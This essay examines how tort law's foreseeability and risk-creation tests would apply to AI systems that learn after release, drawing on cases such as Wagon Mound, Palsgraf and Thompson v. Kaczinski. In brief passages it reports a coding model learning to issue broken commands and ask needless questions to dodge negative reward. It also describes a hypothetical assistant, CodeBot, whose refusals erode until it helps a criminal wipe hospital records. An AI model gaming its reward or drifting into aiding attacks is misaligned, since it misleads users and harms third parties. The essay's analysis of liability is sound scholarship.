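# Foreseeability and risk-creation tests of liability for harm by AI systems that learn after release

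## The two tests, and systems that keep learning after release

Tort law lets a person who has suffered harm claim money from whoever the law holds responsible. A careless act can keep having consequences indefinitely, and no legal system makes the careless person pay for all of them, so courts need a test to decide which ones that person must pay for. One family of tests depends on whether anyone could have foreseen harm of that kind, and another on whether the defendant's conduct raised the chance of it. Judges developed both in disputes over things such as ships, trams and factory dust, which did not alter their own workings between the sale and the accident. Some AI systems do change in that period, a few of them several times a day. A system may then cause injury through behaviour it did not show when its developer (the company that builds and updates it) released it, or when its deployer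 (the business that puts it to use) took it on.

### The elements of negligence

The usual claim is in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main law for foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents), at least until legislators impose stricter rules in advance.

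A claimant has to establish five elements, which the teaching collection Open Casebook lists as duty, breach, cause, proximate cause and harm. This means showing that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach in fact caused the harm, that the harm is closely enough connected to the breach for the defendant to be liable, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found that nearly every American state uses four elements instead, which in practice means treating the two causal ones as one.

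A court can consider both foreseeability and risk creation before it reaches causation. An article in Lawfare describes AI developers as owing care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements are influential summaries of American law, instead bases the duty on risk creation in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. A person ordinarily owes reasonable care when that person's conduct "creates a risk of physical harm", as quoted by the law firm Whitfield & Eddy. Steenson (2023) explains that the Institute moved foreseeability from duty to breach, where it helps to decide whether the defendant was careless.

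The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* takes from the first Restatement (1934) an example that shows the difference between the two causal elements, factual cause and scope of liability. Somebody carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin, which does not explode but cuts a man's toe, and he bleeds to death. To establish factual cause under the but-for test, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. The man would be alive if the can had not been dropped, so dropping it was a factual cause of his death. Scope of liability limits which of the harms a defendant in fact caused the defendant must pay for. Dropping the can was careless because it might explode, so the court must still decide whether the person who dropped it should pay for a death caused by a cut toe.

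Some limit of this sort is hard to avoid because the but-for test counts nearly everything as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, by this test, Henry VIII's obesity was probably a cause of the Spanish Armada's defeat. Lawyers long called the limit "proximate cause". Open Casebook explains that the Restatement (Third) dropped the phrase because the real issue is responsibility, and courts often hold someone liable whose conduct was not the nearest cause of the harm.

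### Stating the tests

Under the foreseeability test, a defendant is liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person in their position could have anticipated. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* uses nearly the same formula, with harm of "the same general type" as the claimant's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two usual reasons for the test. Holding people liable for harm they could not foresee is unfair, and it is pointless because the threat of liability cannot deter someone who sees no danger. The second reason is weaker for a company with a research budget, because the threat may still affect how hard the company looks for dangers.

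The risk-increase test, the main test in the risk-creation family, is a comparison of two probabilities:

P(harm | conduct) > P(harm | lawful alternative)

The left side is the chance of harm of this kind given what the defendant did. The right side is the chance of that harm had the defendant acted lawfully. If the left side is no greater than the right, courts usually refuse liability, even where the harm would not have happened without the conduct. The comparison does not depend on what the defendant knew or could have known, but somebody has to decide what the lawful alternative was and how broadly to describe the harm.

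A claimant can pass the risk-increase test but fail the but-for test on the same facts, because even a small increase in risk satisfies the first. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 people suffer a certain injury when a firm skips a precaution, and 2 in 10,000 when the firm takes it. Skipping the precaution raises the risk. But if skipping it only ever adds injuries, two of every three injured people would have been injured anyway, so no individual claimant can show, on the balance of probabilities, that they would have avoided injury if the firm had taken the precaution.

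The result of both tests can depend on how the harm is described. In the nitroglycerin case, if the harm is "injury to a foot", the dead man's family should pass both tests, because anyone can foresee that a dropped can may land on a foot, and dropping it makes that more likely. If the harm is "death from a cut toe", foreseeability becomes doubtful. If the harm is simply "death", the risk-increase test is met for a bad reason, because dropping nitroglycerin makes death more likely through an explosion, and there was no explosion. Bach-y-Rita (2021), in *The Causal Mechanism Theory of Legal Causation*, calls such results false positives, meaning that the conduct raises the probability of the harm but brings it about in the wrong way. Bach-y-Rita would have courts identify the causal mechanism that makes such conduct dangerous in general, and hold the defendant liable only if the harm came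 about through that mechanism. The harm-within-the-risk test, which limits liability to harm from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, gives a similar answer here.

Judges mix the language of the two tests. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024), in a case about an injured rescuer, recounted a lower court's formula of harm "within the scope of the risks reasonably to be foreseen", which combines risk and foresight.

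### Three uses of risk creation

Lawyers use risk creation for different purposes. One, described above, is to limit liability. A defendant whose conduct caused the harm in fact is not liable if that conduct did not make such harm more likely.

Risk creation can also stand in for proof of causation. Suppose a defendant wrongly destroys the life preserver on a tugboat, and a crewman falls overboard and drowns. Nobody can know whether anyone would have thrown it in time, and far enough. Some courts have in effect asked only whether the victim would have faced the same chance of harm without the wrong. This helps the claimant, who would otherwise lose for lack of evidence.

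The idea is also used to hold a business liable for harm from the risks typical of its activity, even if it was not careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use to the "enterprise liability" theory of 1950s America. According to that theory, if each business pays for the damage it does, as it pays for labour and materials, the prices of its goods will reflect their true cost.

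Raising the probability of a harm is a loose test for causing it, and how much that matters depends on what one thinks tort law is for. Legal economists, including Guido Calabresi, have argued that an activity "causes" a harm in the legal sense if it makes the harm more probable. Philosophers object that this is a poor account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their objection has force if the purpose of liability is to make those who really injured someone put the wrong right, but not if the purpose is to give people efficient incentives.

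### How a released system changes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal development of a large language model as a linear sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means fixing the weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model does. The system can still change in several ways after deployment.

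The most common way a system changes after release is through a developer update. The company gathers feedback, trains a new version, tests it and swaps it for the old one. All the large developers did this in 2025 and 2026. One example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company soon withdrew because it made the model too flattering. The developer controls the content and timing of updates, and a deployer can at most stay on an older version while the developer still offers it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to count this as learning: a company that deploys a system, watches what happens and adjusts it is running its own feedback loop, which the paper calls "human-driven" reinforcement learning.

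Retraining on user data automates more of that loop. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's use of its coding model Composer and turns them into reward signals. It then recalculates all the model's weights and releases a new version every five hours. According to a summary on the programmers' site daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits as a result. The model also learned to issue broken commands, because these avoided a negative reward, and to put off edits by asking needless questions. No programmer at Cursor wrote either behaviour. Users supply the data for this kind of learning, mostly without thinking about it, and the developer chooses what to reward.

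In continuous updating, a system's weights change while it is in use, with no separate training phase. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that this had not yet reached frontier models at scale, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the research models as far smaller than a consumer product. Smaller specialised systems are further along. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports a continual-learning feature from MVTec for factory vision software. When the deployer does the retraining, as a factory might, it also takes over control of what the system learns.

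A system with stored memory saves notes about a user or a task and reads them back later, without changing the model's weights. Some agents also revise their own written instructions, which Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts as a further form of learning. Memory was common in consumer chatbots by 2025. The developer builds the mechanism, while deployers and users supply the contents and can often delete them. Memory is much easier to repair than weights because anyone with access can delete a bad note, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a model's weights.

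A company can be both a developer and a deployer. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Composer 2.5 caused harm, Cursor would be both a user of Moonshot's model and the developer of its own.

### Where learning strains each test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and refuses to write malware. Most users who object to its refusals are legitimate security staff or annoyed programmers. CodeBot learns from users' satisfaction and refuses less often over thousands of conversations. Suppose that after six months it helps a criminal destroy a hospital's records.

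In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) conclude that if a system learned its harmful behaviour after release, a claimant would find it very hard to prove that the system was negligently designed or defective, and especially that the problem already existed at release. A claimant may do better by pointing to later conduct, such as leaving the learning switched on without checking what the system was learning.

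Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that outputs are hard to predict, particularly in systems that keep learning, but argues that the general kind of output from existing systems is foreseeable, and that legal writers exaggerate when they treat the technology as beyond anyone's foresight. This seems right for CodeBot. Nobody could have predicted the day or the hospital, but a developer that rewards a model for pleasing users can expect it to refuse somewhat less often, especially once others have published the warning. The argument applies less clearly to behaviour that no one has yet described. Fernández Llorca and colleagues stress that a frozen model can also behave unpredictably, when its training data represent the world badly or when it has fitted those data too closely.

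The risk-increase test is hard to apply to systems that keep learning because it is unclear which lawful alternative should serve as the baseline. For CodeBot as it stood in month six, the alternative might be the version frozen at release, a version with slower and better-tested updates, or no product at all, and each gives a different baseline. Accident statistics may not help much either, since two copies of one system can come to behave differently in different surroundings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that it becomes harder to tell whether the original training, the later learning or some interaction of the two caused the harm.

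Still, better record-keeping can partly solve the problem of a missing baseline. A developer that saves old versions of a system can run them beside the new one. The comparison is simpler when the system learns by storing notes, because an expert can run the same model with and without them. Cursor measured whether retraining led users to keep more edits, and a company that can measure that can also measure some harms. But the defendant holds the records, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to establish liability properly after an accident.

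All this would matter less if regulators kept learning systems off the market, which some thought likely in 2022. That year, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's research centre, analysed hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. They largely set aside continuous learning. They reasoned that safety rules certify a particular version of a product, so regulators were unlikely to allow learning that could change its behaviour afterwards, especially where it could hurt people. They cited a preliminary consensus against such learning in vehicle regulation, and the draft EU AI Act, which required a new assessment after any substantial change.

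The expectation does not hold for software that needs no such certificate, as Composer shows. Whether it holds for certified products is unsettled. The draft Act made an exception for changes that the provider determines in advance, and the version adopted in 2024 kept it, but it is not yet clear how much learning the exception will cover.

### What alignment investment buys

Alignment investment is spending that lowers the chance of a system acting against what its makers and users intend. Before release, it pays for testing, written records of design choices, and research into training methods. Gilbert and colleagues propose "Reward Reports", documents that set out what feedback a system learns from, what it optimises, and when the developer must revise the report.

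For a system that keeps learning, much of the useful spending comes after release, on monitoring, logs of what the system learned from each update, repair and, at worst, withdrawal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on how far a system may drift from its tested state, with automatic re-testing when it exceeds them, but admits that such tools are not fully developed. Some post-release spending is already visible. The newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and that OpenAI had disclosed nine incidents of misalignment.

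Herbosch points out that small gains in accuracy take sharply rising amounts of data and time, so past some point further precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. Ramakrishnan raises the more awkward problem that fear of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. Foreseeability makes this worse in one respect, because a developer that finds a danger through testing can no longer call it unforeseeable, as it could have tried to do without the test. The legal standard is meant to address this by holding developers to what a reasonable developer would have found. But if hardly anyone outside the leading companies is able to look for these dangers, a court may have little to judge those companies by except their own usual practice.

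## The Wagon Mound oil fire and the foreseeability test

Before 1961, English courts held careless defendants liable for harm that followed directly from their carelessness, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. The leading authority was Re Polemis, a Court of Appeal decision of 1921. Stevedores working on a ship let a rope catch on some boards, and one board fell into the hold. It struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The arbitrators who first heard the claim found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, although a reasonable person might have expected a falling board to do the ship some damage. The Court of Appeal made the charterers, who had hired the ship and were responsible for the stevedores, pay for the whole loss.

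Under this rule, foreseeability mattered only in deciding whether the defendant had been careless. Lord Sumner had said in the House of Lords a year earlier that what a reasonable person would have anticipated "goes to culpability, not to compensation". There is a case for the rule, since the shipowners had done nothing wrong and would otherwise have borne the loss themselves. Its weakness was the word "direct", which judges never managed to define. In 1933 the House of Lords explained Polemis as a case about "immediate physical consequences", and Lord Denning later spoke of an "immediate or precipitating cause", but trial judges could not tell from either phrase where liability should stop.

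### Why the dock owner lost in 1961

The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected Polemis in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call The Wagon Mound, after the ship.

In the early hours of 30 October 1951, the crew of the Wagon Mound carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour while the ship was taking on fuel. By mid-morning the oil lay thick along the shore near a timber wharf about 600 feet away, where Morts Dock's workmen were using welding equipment to refit another ship, the Corrimal. According to the Privy Council, the dock's works manager stopped the welding and asked the manager of the oil company's wharf whether it was safe to continue. From the answer and his own beliefs about furnace oil, he concluded that it was. Work resumed, with orders to keep flammable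 material from falling into the oil. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell from the wharf onto cotton waste floating on a piece of debris. The waste caught fire and ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

After hearing evidence from a distinguished scientist, the trial judge found that the ship's operators did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The ordinary view at the time was that it would not. According to a 1959 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, Mr Justice Manning of the New South Wales court remarked that people generally regarded such oil as safe before this fire. Morts Dock had argued at the trial that the ship must have spilled petrol, because furnace oil could not have caught fire.

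The oil had also congealed on the dock's slipways. That damage was slight and the dock claimed nothing for it, but under Polemis it was enough to make the defendants' carelessness actionable, and they were then liable for the fire as a direct consequence of that carelessness. The New South Wales judges felt bound to find for the dock. Manning was openly reluctant and hoped a higher court would soon say something he could apply.

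Viscount Simonds, giving the Privy Council's judgment, relied on three arguments. First, it seemed wrong to him that a person guilty of a slight lapse, which threatened only trivial damage, should pay for every consequence "however unforeseeable and however grave". Second, he denied that culpability and compensation were separate questions. He reasoned that a person is liable only for some particular damage, so a court that judges carelessness by what the defendant should have foreseen ought to ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the damage in the claim. Third, he argued that the directness rule led courts into causal puzzles they could not solve.

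Simonds illustrated the point about culpability with two neighbours. Suppose one careless act does the same unforeseeable damage to A and C, and also does A some minor foreseeable damage. Under Polemis, A recovers everything and C recovers nothing, which is hard to defend. The example shows that the old rule was inconsistent, but compensating C as well would remove the inconsistency. The case for compensating neither depends on the argument about fairness.

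The new test was whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The dock's negligence claim failed because the fire was not foreseeable, although the fouling of the slipways was. English courts soon adopted the test, even though the decision did not formally bind them.

### Why the shipowners won in 1966

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued the same defendants, and their appeal reached the Privy Council in 1966 with different evidence. According to the trial findings in Open Casebook's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, the Wagon Mound's officers would have regarded furnace oil as very difficult to ignite on water. If they had thought about fire, they would have considered it possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. On this evidence a reasonable person would have seen a small risk of fire, rather than no risk as in the dock owners' case.

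Lord Reid, who had also sat in 1961, suggested why the dock had not proved that the fire was foreseeable. The dock's own men had done the welding, so if it had shown that a ship's engineer should have foreseen a fire, the defendants could have replied that the dock's manager should have foreseen it too. In New South Wales, a claimant's own negligence was then a complete defence. The shipowners did not face this risk in their claim. The 1961 finding that the fire was unforeseeable therefore depended partly on what the dock had reason to prove.

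The shipowners still had to show that it was careless to ignore so small a risk. In a passage quoted in the summary of *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, Lord Reid said that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. In the passage that E-Law Resources' *The Wagon Mound No.2 [1967] 1 AC 617 Privy Council* reproduces, he observed that so much oil must have taken a considerable time to escape, and that a vigilant engineer would have noticed the leak early. Stopping it would have cost nothing, so there was no valid reason to neglect the risk.

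This is close to the formula that the American judge Learned Hand had proposed in 1947. Hand called it negligent to omit a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If the chance of a fire was 1 in 10,000 and the fire would do £1 million of damage, the expected loss was £100. That would not justify rebuilding the ship's fuel system, but it would easily justify closing a valve.

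*Trouble on Oiled Waters* (Cambridge Law Journal, 1967) complained that the one thing nobody could have foreseen was the "complex forensic tangle" the two decisions produced. The decisions are consistent, though, because each depends on its own evidence about what a ship's engineer ought to have known. They suggest that a single credible report of a failure in a learning system could change a developer's legal position considerably, at least where the precaution is cheap. Often it won't be, because the obvious precaution is to stop the system learning, and customers may be paying for the learning.

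### Palsgraf: duty or cause

American judges had divided over a related question in 1928, in Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad. A man ran for a moving train with a package wrapped in newspaper. One railway guard pulled him aboard while another pushed from behind, and the package fell onto the rails. The fireworks inside exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform toppled onto Helen Palsgraf. A jury awarded her damages, but New York's highest court reversed the award by four votes to three.

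Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo treated the case as a question of duty. The guards may have been careless towards the man or his package, but nothing about the package suggested danger to a woman standing far down the platform. Cardozo wrote, "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." The guards had not been negligent towards her, so the question of proximate cause did not arise.

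Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable danger. In his view, once the guards had broken that duty, the railway was liable to anyone they in fact injured, within the limits of proximate cause. He admitted that those limits were a matter of convenience, public policy and rough justice. Foreseeability helped to set them, as did nearness in time and space and the number of intervening events.

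The disagreement matters because in American courts the judge decides whether there was a duty, while the jury normally decides proximate cause. If foreseeability belongs to duty, a judge can dismiss a claim before any jury hears it. Later lawyers have not always followed Cardozo's classification. In *Causation and Foreseeability*, Grady (2013) presents Palsgraf as the classic case on proximate cause, although Cardozo had said that the case did not concern proximate cause.

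### How broadly to describe the harm

The 1961 test is whether the "kind" of damage was foreseeable, but the Privy Council did not explain how to sort damage into kinds. Two British cases and an older American one show how much depends on that sorting.

In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps burning around it, while they took a tea break. Two boys explored the hole, and a lamp fell in. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning one of the boys, who was eight. The Scottish courts rejected the claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords reversed the decision, holding that anyone could foresee that a paraffin lamp might burn a child, and that it did not matter that the burns happened in a surprising way.

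Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964) had the opposite outcome to Hughes. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten salt at about 800°C. About a minute later, the heat caused a chemical change in the cover that nobody at the time knew was possible, and the vat erupted over a man standing nearby. His lawyers argued that a splash was foreseeable, and that an eruption was only a larger way of throwing hot liquid at people. The Court of Appeal disagreed and treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The man would probably have won if the judges had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", just as the boy in Hughes would have lost if the House of Lords had described his as "injury by paraffin explosion".

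In United Novelty v. Daniels, a Mississippi case decided in 1949, a nineteen-year-old was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol in a small room that had a gas heater with an open flame. A rat ran out of one of the machines, its fur soaked in petrol, and took shelter under the heater. It caught fire and ran back to the machine, where the vapour exploded and killed the young man. The court upheld the award against his employer. The employer was careless to have someone use petrol near an open flame, and it did not matter that nobody could have foreseen a rat bringing the two together.

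*Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) recounts how the American torts scholar Clarence Morris stated the general problem in 1952. No jury would call the most typical accidents unforeseeable or the most freakish ones foreseeable. For the large group in between, the accident is unforeseeable if the court describes the facts in detail and foreseeable if it describes them generally. Morris found no legal authority for choosing between the descriptions. The philosopher Michael Moore has since called this the "multiple description problem", and distinguishes it from ordinary vagueness. Even if the word "foreseeable" is perfectly clear, every accident has many true descriptions, and the test gives different answers for them.

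The judges in Palsgraf disagreed in this way, according to Witt and Savige, though both descriptions of the accident are accurate. Cardozo used something like the detailed description, under which it was hardly foreseeable that helping a man carrying a parcel wrapped in newspaper would set off fireworks and hurt someone many feet away. Andrews used something like the general one, under which it was quite foreseeable that careless railway staff might injure passengers on a platform.

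### The trampoline and section 29

The American Law Institute tried to reduce the difficulty by using a different test. Section 29 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts limits liability to physical harms that "result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", which is called the harm-within-the-risk test. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) gives the usual illustration, in which a father hands a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might fire it, but an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the father is not liable for the injury.

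The idea is much older than the Restatement. In Gorris v Scott, an English case of 1874, a shipowner ignored a rule that animals must travel in pens, and the claimant's sheep washed overboard. The sheep would have been safe in pens, but the claim failed because the rule was meant to stop the spread of disease. Witt and Savige give a later example from the torts scholar Robert Keeton, in which a chef leaves rat poison near a stove. The chef is liable if the poison gets into the food, but not if it explodes in the heat and injures a delivery man, assuming poisoning was the only danger that made it careless to leave the poison there.

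Iowa's Supreme Court adopted the test in Thompson v. Kaczinski (2009). A couple took a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured in their yard, about 38 feet from a country road. Some weeks later a storm blew the top into the road, and a driver, Charles Thompson, swerved to avoid it and crashed. The lower courts dismissed Thompson's claim. The Iowa Court of Appeals reasoned that the couple owed no duty because they could not reasonably have foreseen that the trampoline would end up in the road.

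The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial. It followed the Restatement and removed foreseeability from the question of duty, so the couple owed ordinary care like anyone else. On scope of liability, it asked which risks could have made it careless to leave the pieces loose, and whether Thompson's accident was one of them. A jury could find that the couple should have known that strong winds sometimes blow in Iowa in September and might carry the pieces a short way into the road, endangering motorists. The crash fell within the scope of liability if that danger was what made their conduct careless.

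That reasoning still relies on what the couple should have known, and the Restatement was written to work that way. Zipursky explains that under section 3, carelessness depends on the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. An unforeseeable danger cannot have made the conduct careless, so it cannot be one of the risks that count under section 29. In its commentary, the Institute calls a foreseeability test in negligence cases "essentially consistent" with section 29, but it prefers the risk wording because a foreseeability test alone leaves unclear who had to foresee what, and when.

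Zipursky points out that the two tests can still give different results. Anyone can foresee that a child might drop a gun on someone's foot, so the injury passes the foreseeability test, but it fails the harm-within-the-risk test. So in negligence, section 29 requires both that the harm be foreseeable and that it match the particular carelessness. Section 30 adds a separate rule for carelessness that does not generally increase the risk of the harm that occurred.

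When a court applies section 29, the claimant's allegation of carelessness narrows the ways the harm can be described. The judge starts by listing the dangers that a jury could treat as the reason for calling the conduct careless, rather than by asking generally what was foreseeable. The judge then checks whether the claimant's harm is on the list, but must still decide how broadly to word each danger. In Doughty, "splashing" and "burning people with molten salt" would both have been reasonable ways to word the danger, and they give opposite results.

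### Whether foreseeability is too vague

Leon Green, a prominent twentieth-century American torts scholar, thought that judges and juries decided cases by weighing the facts with common sense, then used the word "foreseeability" to cover what they had done. Witt and Savige quote his description of the standard as "a loose cover-all without integrity". Green did see some use in this looseness, since it let sensible people reach sensible results, but that is reassuring only when the people deciding share the same values.

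Critics of the foreseeability test can point to many decisions that are hard to reconcile, and *Figuring Foreseeability* (Owen, 2009) lists pairs of them. A Wisconsin court held it foreseeable that children would play with a petrol can that lacked a childproof top, while a Maryland court held the danger unforeseeable as a matter of law where the label warned against keeping the can in living areas. One federal court held that fertiliser makers could not reasonably foresee the use of their product in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Another held that an aircraft manufacturer might reasonably have foreseen that an insecure cockpit would help hijackers to endanger people on the ground, as happened in 2001. Some of these differences can be explained, for instance by the warning label, but a lawyer could not have predicted all the results from the word "foreseeable".

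Owen concedes that the test is vague but defends it on moral grounds. Owen argues that blaming people for a harm means saying they should have chosen differently, which they could have done only if they were able to see that the harm might follow. On this view, foreseeability is part of the meaning of wrongful conduct, so a legal system that dropped the word would soon need another for the same idea. This argument supports requiring some foresight, but it does not settle how a judge should describe the harm, which is mostly what the critics complain about.

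What counts as foreseeable has also changed. In 1866 New York's highest court held that a person who carelessly starts a fire cannot expect it to spread to a second building. By 1916 Cardozo could call injury to the eventual users of a badly made car "almost inevitable". Witt and Savige attribute the change partly to insurance and large industry, which led courts to look at accidents statistically. An accident that is very unlikely to happen to any one customer is nearly certain to happen to somebody among a million. A company whose assistant has millions of users will find it hard to argue that a failure was unforeseeable merely because it was rare.

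### Whether judges take over the jury's question

Jonathan Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability* (2005) argues against using foreseeability to decide duty. Whether a defendant should have foreseen a danger depends on the facts of the case, so a jury should decide it, he argues. A judge who calls it a question of "duty" can answer it alone and end the case. The Restatement (Third) relied on Cardi's article when it told courts to base "no duty" rulings on stated reasons of policy or principle. Arizona's Supreme Court followed the article and the Restatement in 2007, holding that foreseeability is no longer a factor in deciding duty in that state.

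Zipursky answers that this is not the law in most of the United States. He counted forty-seven states whose courts give foreseeability a significant role in deciding whether a duty exists. A second objection is that policy reasons often include foresight about whole classes of people. For example, when courts decide whether gun manufacturers owe a duty to people whom criminals shoot, they consider how well manufacturers in general can anticipate what buyers will do. Zipursky would let judges consider foreseeability for a whole category of cases and leave the individual defendant's foresight to the jury.

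Removing foreseeability from duty does not always help claimants. In an Arizona case that Zipursky describes, a fifteen-year-old runaway died while traffic officers were pursuing him. The authorities made little effort to identify him and buried him without telling his family, who learned of his death two months later. His mother sued, arguing that distress to the next of kin was plainly foreseeable. The appeal court said that foreseeability was no longer relevant to duty, and she lost. Removing foreseeability deprives defendants of an argument where the law starts by assuming a duty, as it does for people who physically endanger others, but it deprives claimants of one where the law starts by assuming no duty.

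That may matter for AI. The ordinary duty of care should cover a developer that releases a dangerous update, because releasing it is an act. But a developer that merely fails to stop a deployer from retraining its model badly may say that it did nothing. A claimant asking a court to recognise a new duty will then want to argue that the harm was foreseeable.

### Whether harm within the risk is a defensible limit

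Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore, in *Negligence in the Air* (2002), argue that the harm-within-the-risk test is both unfair and incoherent. Their fairness argument builds on Judge Henry Friendly's 1964 opinion in the Kinsman Transit case. In January 1959 a badly moored cargo ship broke loose on the Buffalo River and struck a second ship. Both drifted into a drawbridge whose operator had gone to a tavern and had not raised it. The ships and ice dammed the river, flooding property for miles upstream. Friendly saw no reason to excuse a careless defendant from a large and unlikely loss when the risk of a smaller loss "of the same general sort, from the same forces" was reason enough to take care. Hurd and Moore go further. They think it fairer for a careless defendant to bear a loss than for a blameless victim to bear it, even when the loss lies outside the risk that made the conduct careless.

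The charge of incoherence is partly the description problem again, since a court can word a "risk" as broadly or narrowly as it can word a harm. There is a further difficulty in the Hand formula. Moore reads it as counting every possible harm, however unlikely, at a discount for its probability:

B < P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + P₃L₃ + …

Suppose a precaution costs 10, and omitting it creates one risk with an expected cost of 6 and another with an expected cost of 7. Omitting it is careless because the combined expected cost of 13 exceeds 10, though neither risk would have been enough alone. It is then hard to say which risk "made the conduct tortious" without saying that every risk in the sum did. But then even the most freakish risks count, and the test excludes almost nothing.

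The sum should include only the risks that the precaution would have reduced, which solves part of this problem. If the child had been given an unloaded gun, it would have been just as likely to land on someone's foot, so that danger was not a reason for the precaution, and section 29 rightly excludes it. This does not help with remote harms that the precaution would have made slightly less likely, and a court still has to use judgment to decide which of those to count.

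Zipursky accepts the test but thinks the Restatement's drafters defended it badly. They called it simple, though it is no simpler than foreseeability, and they said it limits liability by the reasons for imposing it, which nearly repeats the rule. Zipursky instead argues that the wrong in negligence is injuring someone by failing to guard against that sort of injury. If the law's purpose were to penalise careless conduct, it would be odd to release a careless defendant because the harm took an unexpected form, but nobody can sue over carelessness that injures no one. The man with the hurt foot can say that the father was careless and that he himself was hurt, but not that the father carelessly failed to protect him from falling objects.

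This reply answers the fairness objection for anyone who shares Zipursky's view that tort law exists to let injured people seek redress from those who wronged them. Readers who think tort law exists to compensate victims, or to make companies careful, have less reason to accept it. The reply also doesn't solve the description problem, because someone must still decide what "that sort of injury" covers.

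### Settled conventions

Witt and Savige ask how a test that critics have called meaningless for a century has kept spreading. They agree that the word "foreseeable" settles little by itself. They attribute the test's spread to lawyers gradually agreeing on how to use the word in recurring situations, and they argue that these conventions largely determine outcomes.

Under some conventions, courts do not need to decide what the defendant could have foreseen. Courts treat rescuers as foreseeable without asking whether the particular defendant could have expected a rescue. A defendant who injures someone with an unusually thin skull pays for the whole injury, however surprising its extent. In the Buffalo case, the owners of grain stuck on a ship in the harbour lost their suit under a long-standing rule against claims for purely financial loss, whether or not their loss was foreseeable.

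Other conventions determine how much detail the court puts into the description. The best example is that contract lawyers ask about the particular loss and tort lawyers about the general type, though the wording of their tests is nearly the same. In Hadley v. Baxendale (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's crankshaft late, and the miller could recover lost profits only if the carrier had known of the special circumstances that made the delay so costly. If Witt and Savige are right, courts will ask a more detailed question when a business sues its AI supplier for breach of contract than when a stranger injured by the same system sues in tort.

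Moore objects that any case can be framed in too many ways for conventions to control them all. Witt and Savige reply that a lawsuit has two sides, which makes foreseeability workable in practice even if a philosopher could always invent another description. They worry more about political division, because conventions depend on judges, lawyers and jurors agreeing about what the law is for.

Their account seems to fit the decisions better than the view that foreseeability means nothing, and it explains why road accidents cause courts so little trouble while textbooks dwell on freak fires. It is less help with new technology, because conventions come from repeated cases and courts have seen very few injuries from systems that changed after release. Until they have seen more, lawyers on each side will propose the description that suits them.

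### One failure, described three ways

Suppose a hospital sues the developer of CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that learned to refuse less often and helped a criminal destroy the hospital's records. This case can show how much latitude courts will have in applying the foreseeability test.

The hospital's lawyers might describe the harm as damage to computer systems by someone misusing a coding assistant. Any developer can foresee that harm, and this one evidently did, since it trained CodeBot to refuse requests for help with such misuse. On this description, the hospital's claim passes the foreseeability test. The developer might answer that the criminal's deliberate act should break the chain of causation, but Simonds said in 1961 that a defendant who could foresee the intervening events does not escape liability merely because the damage was indirect.

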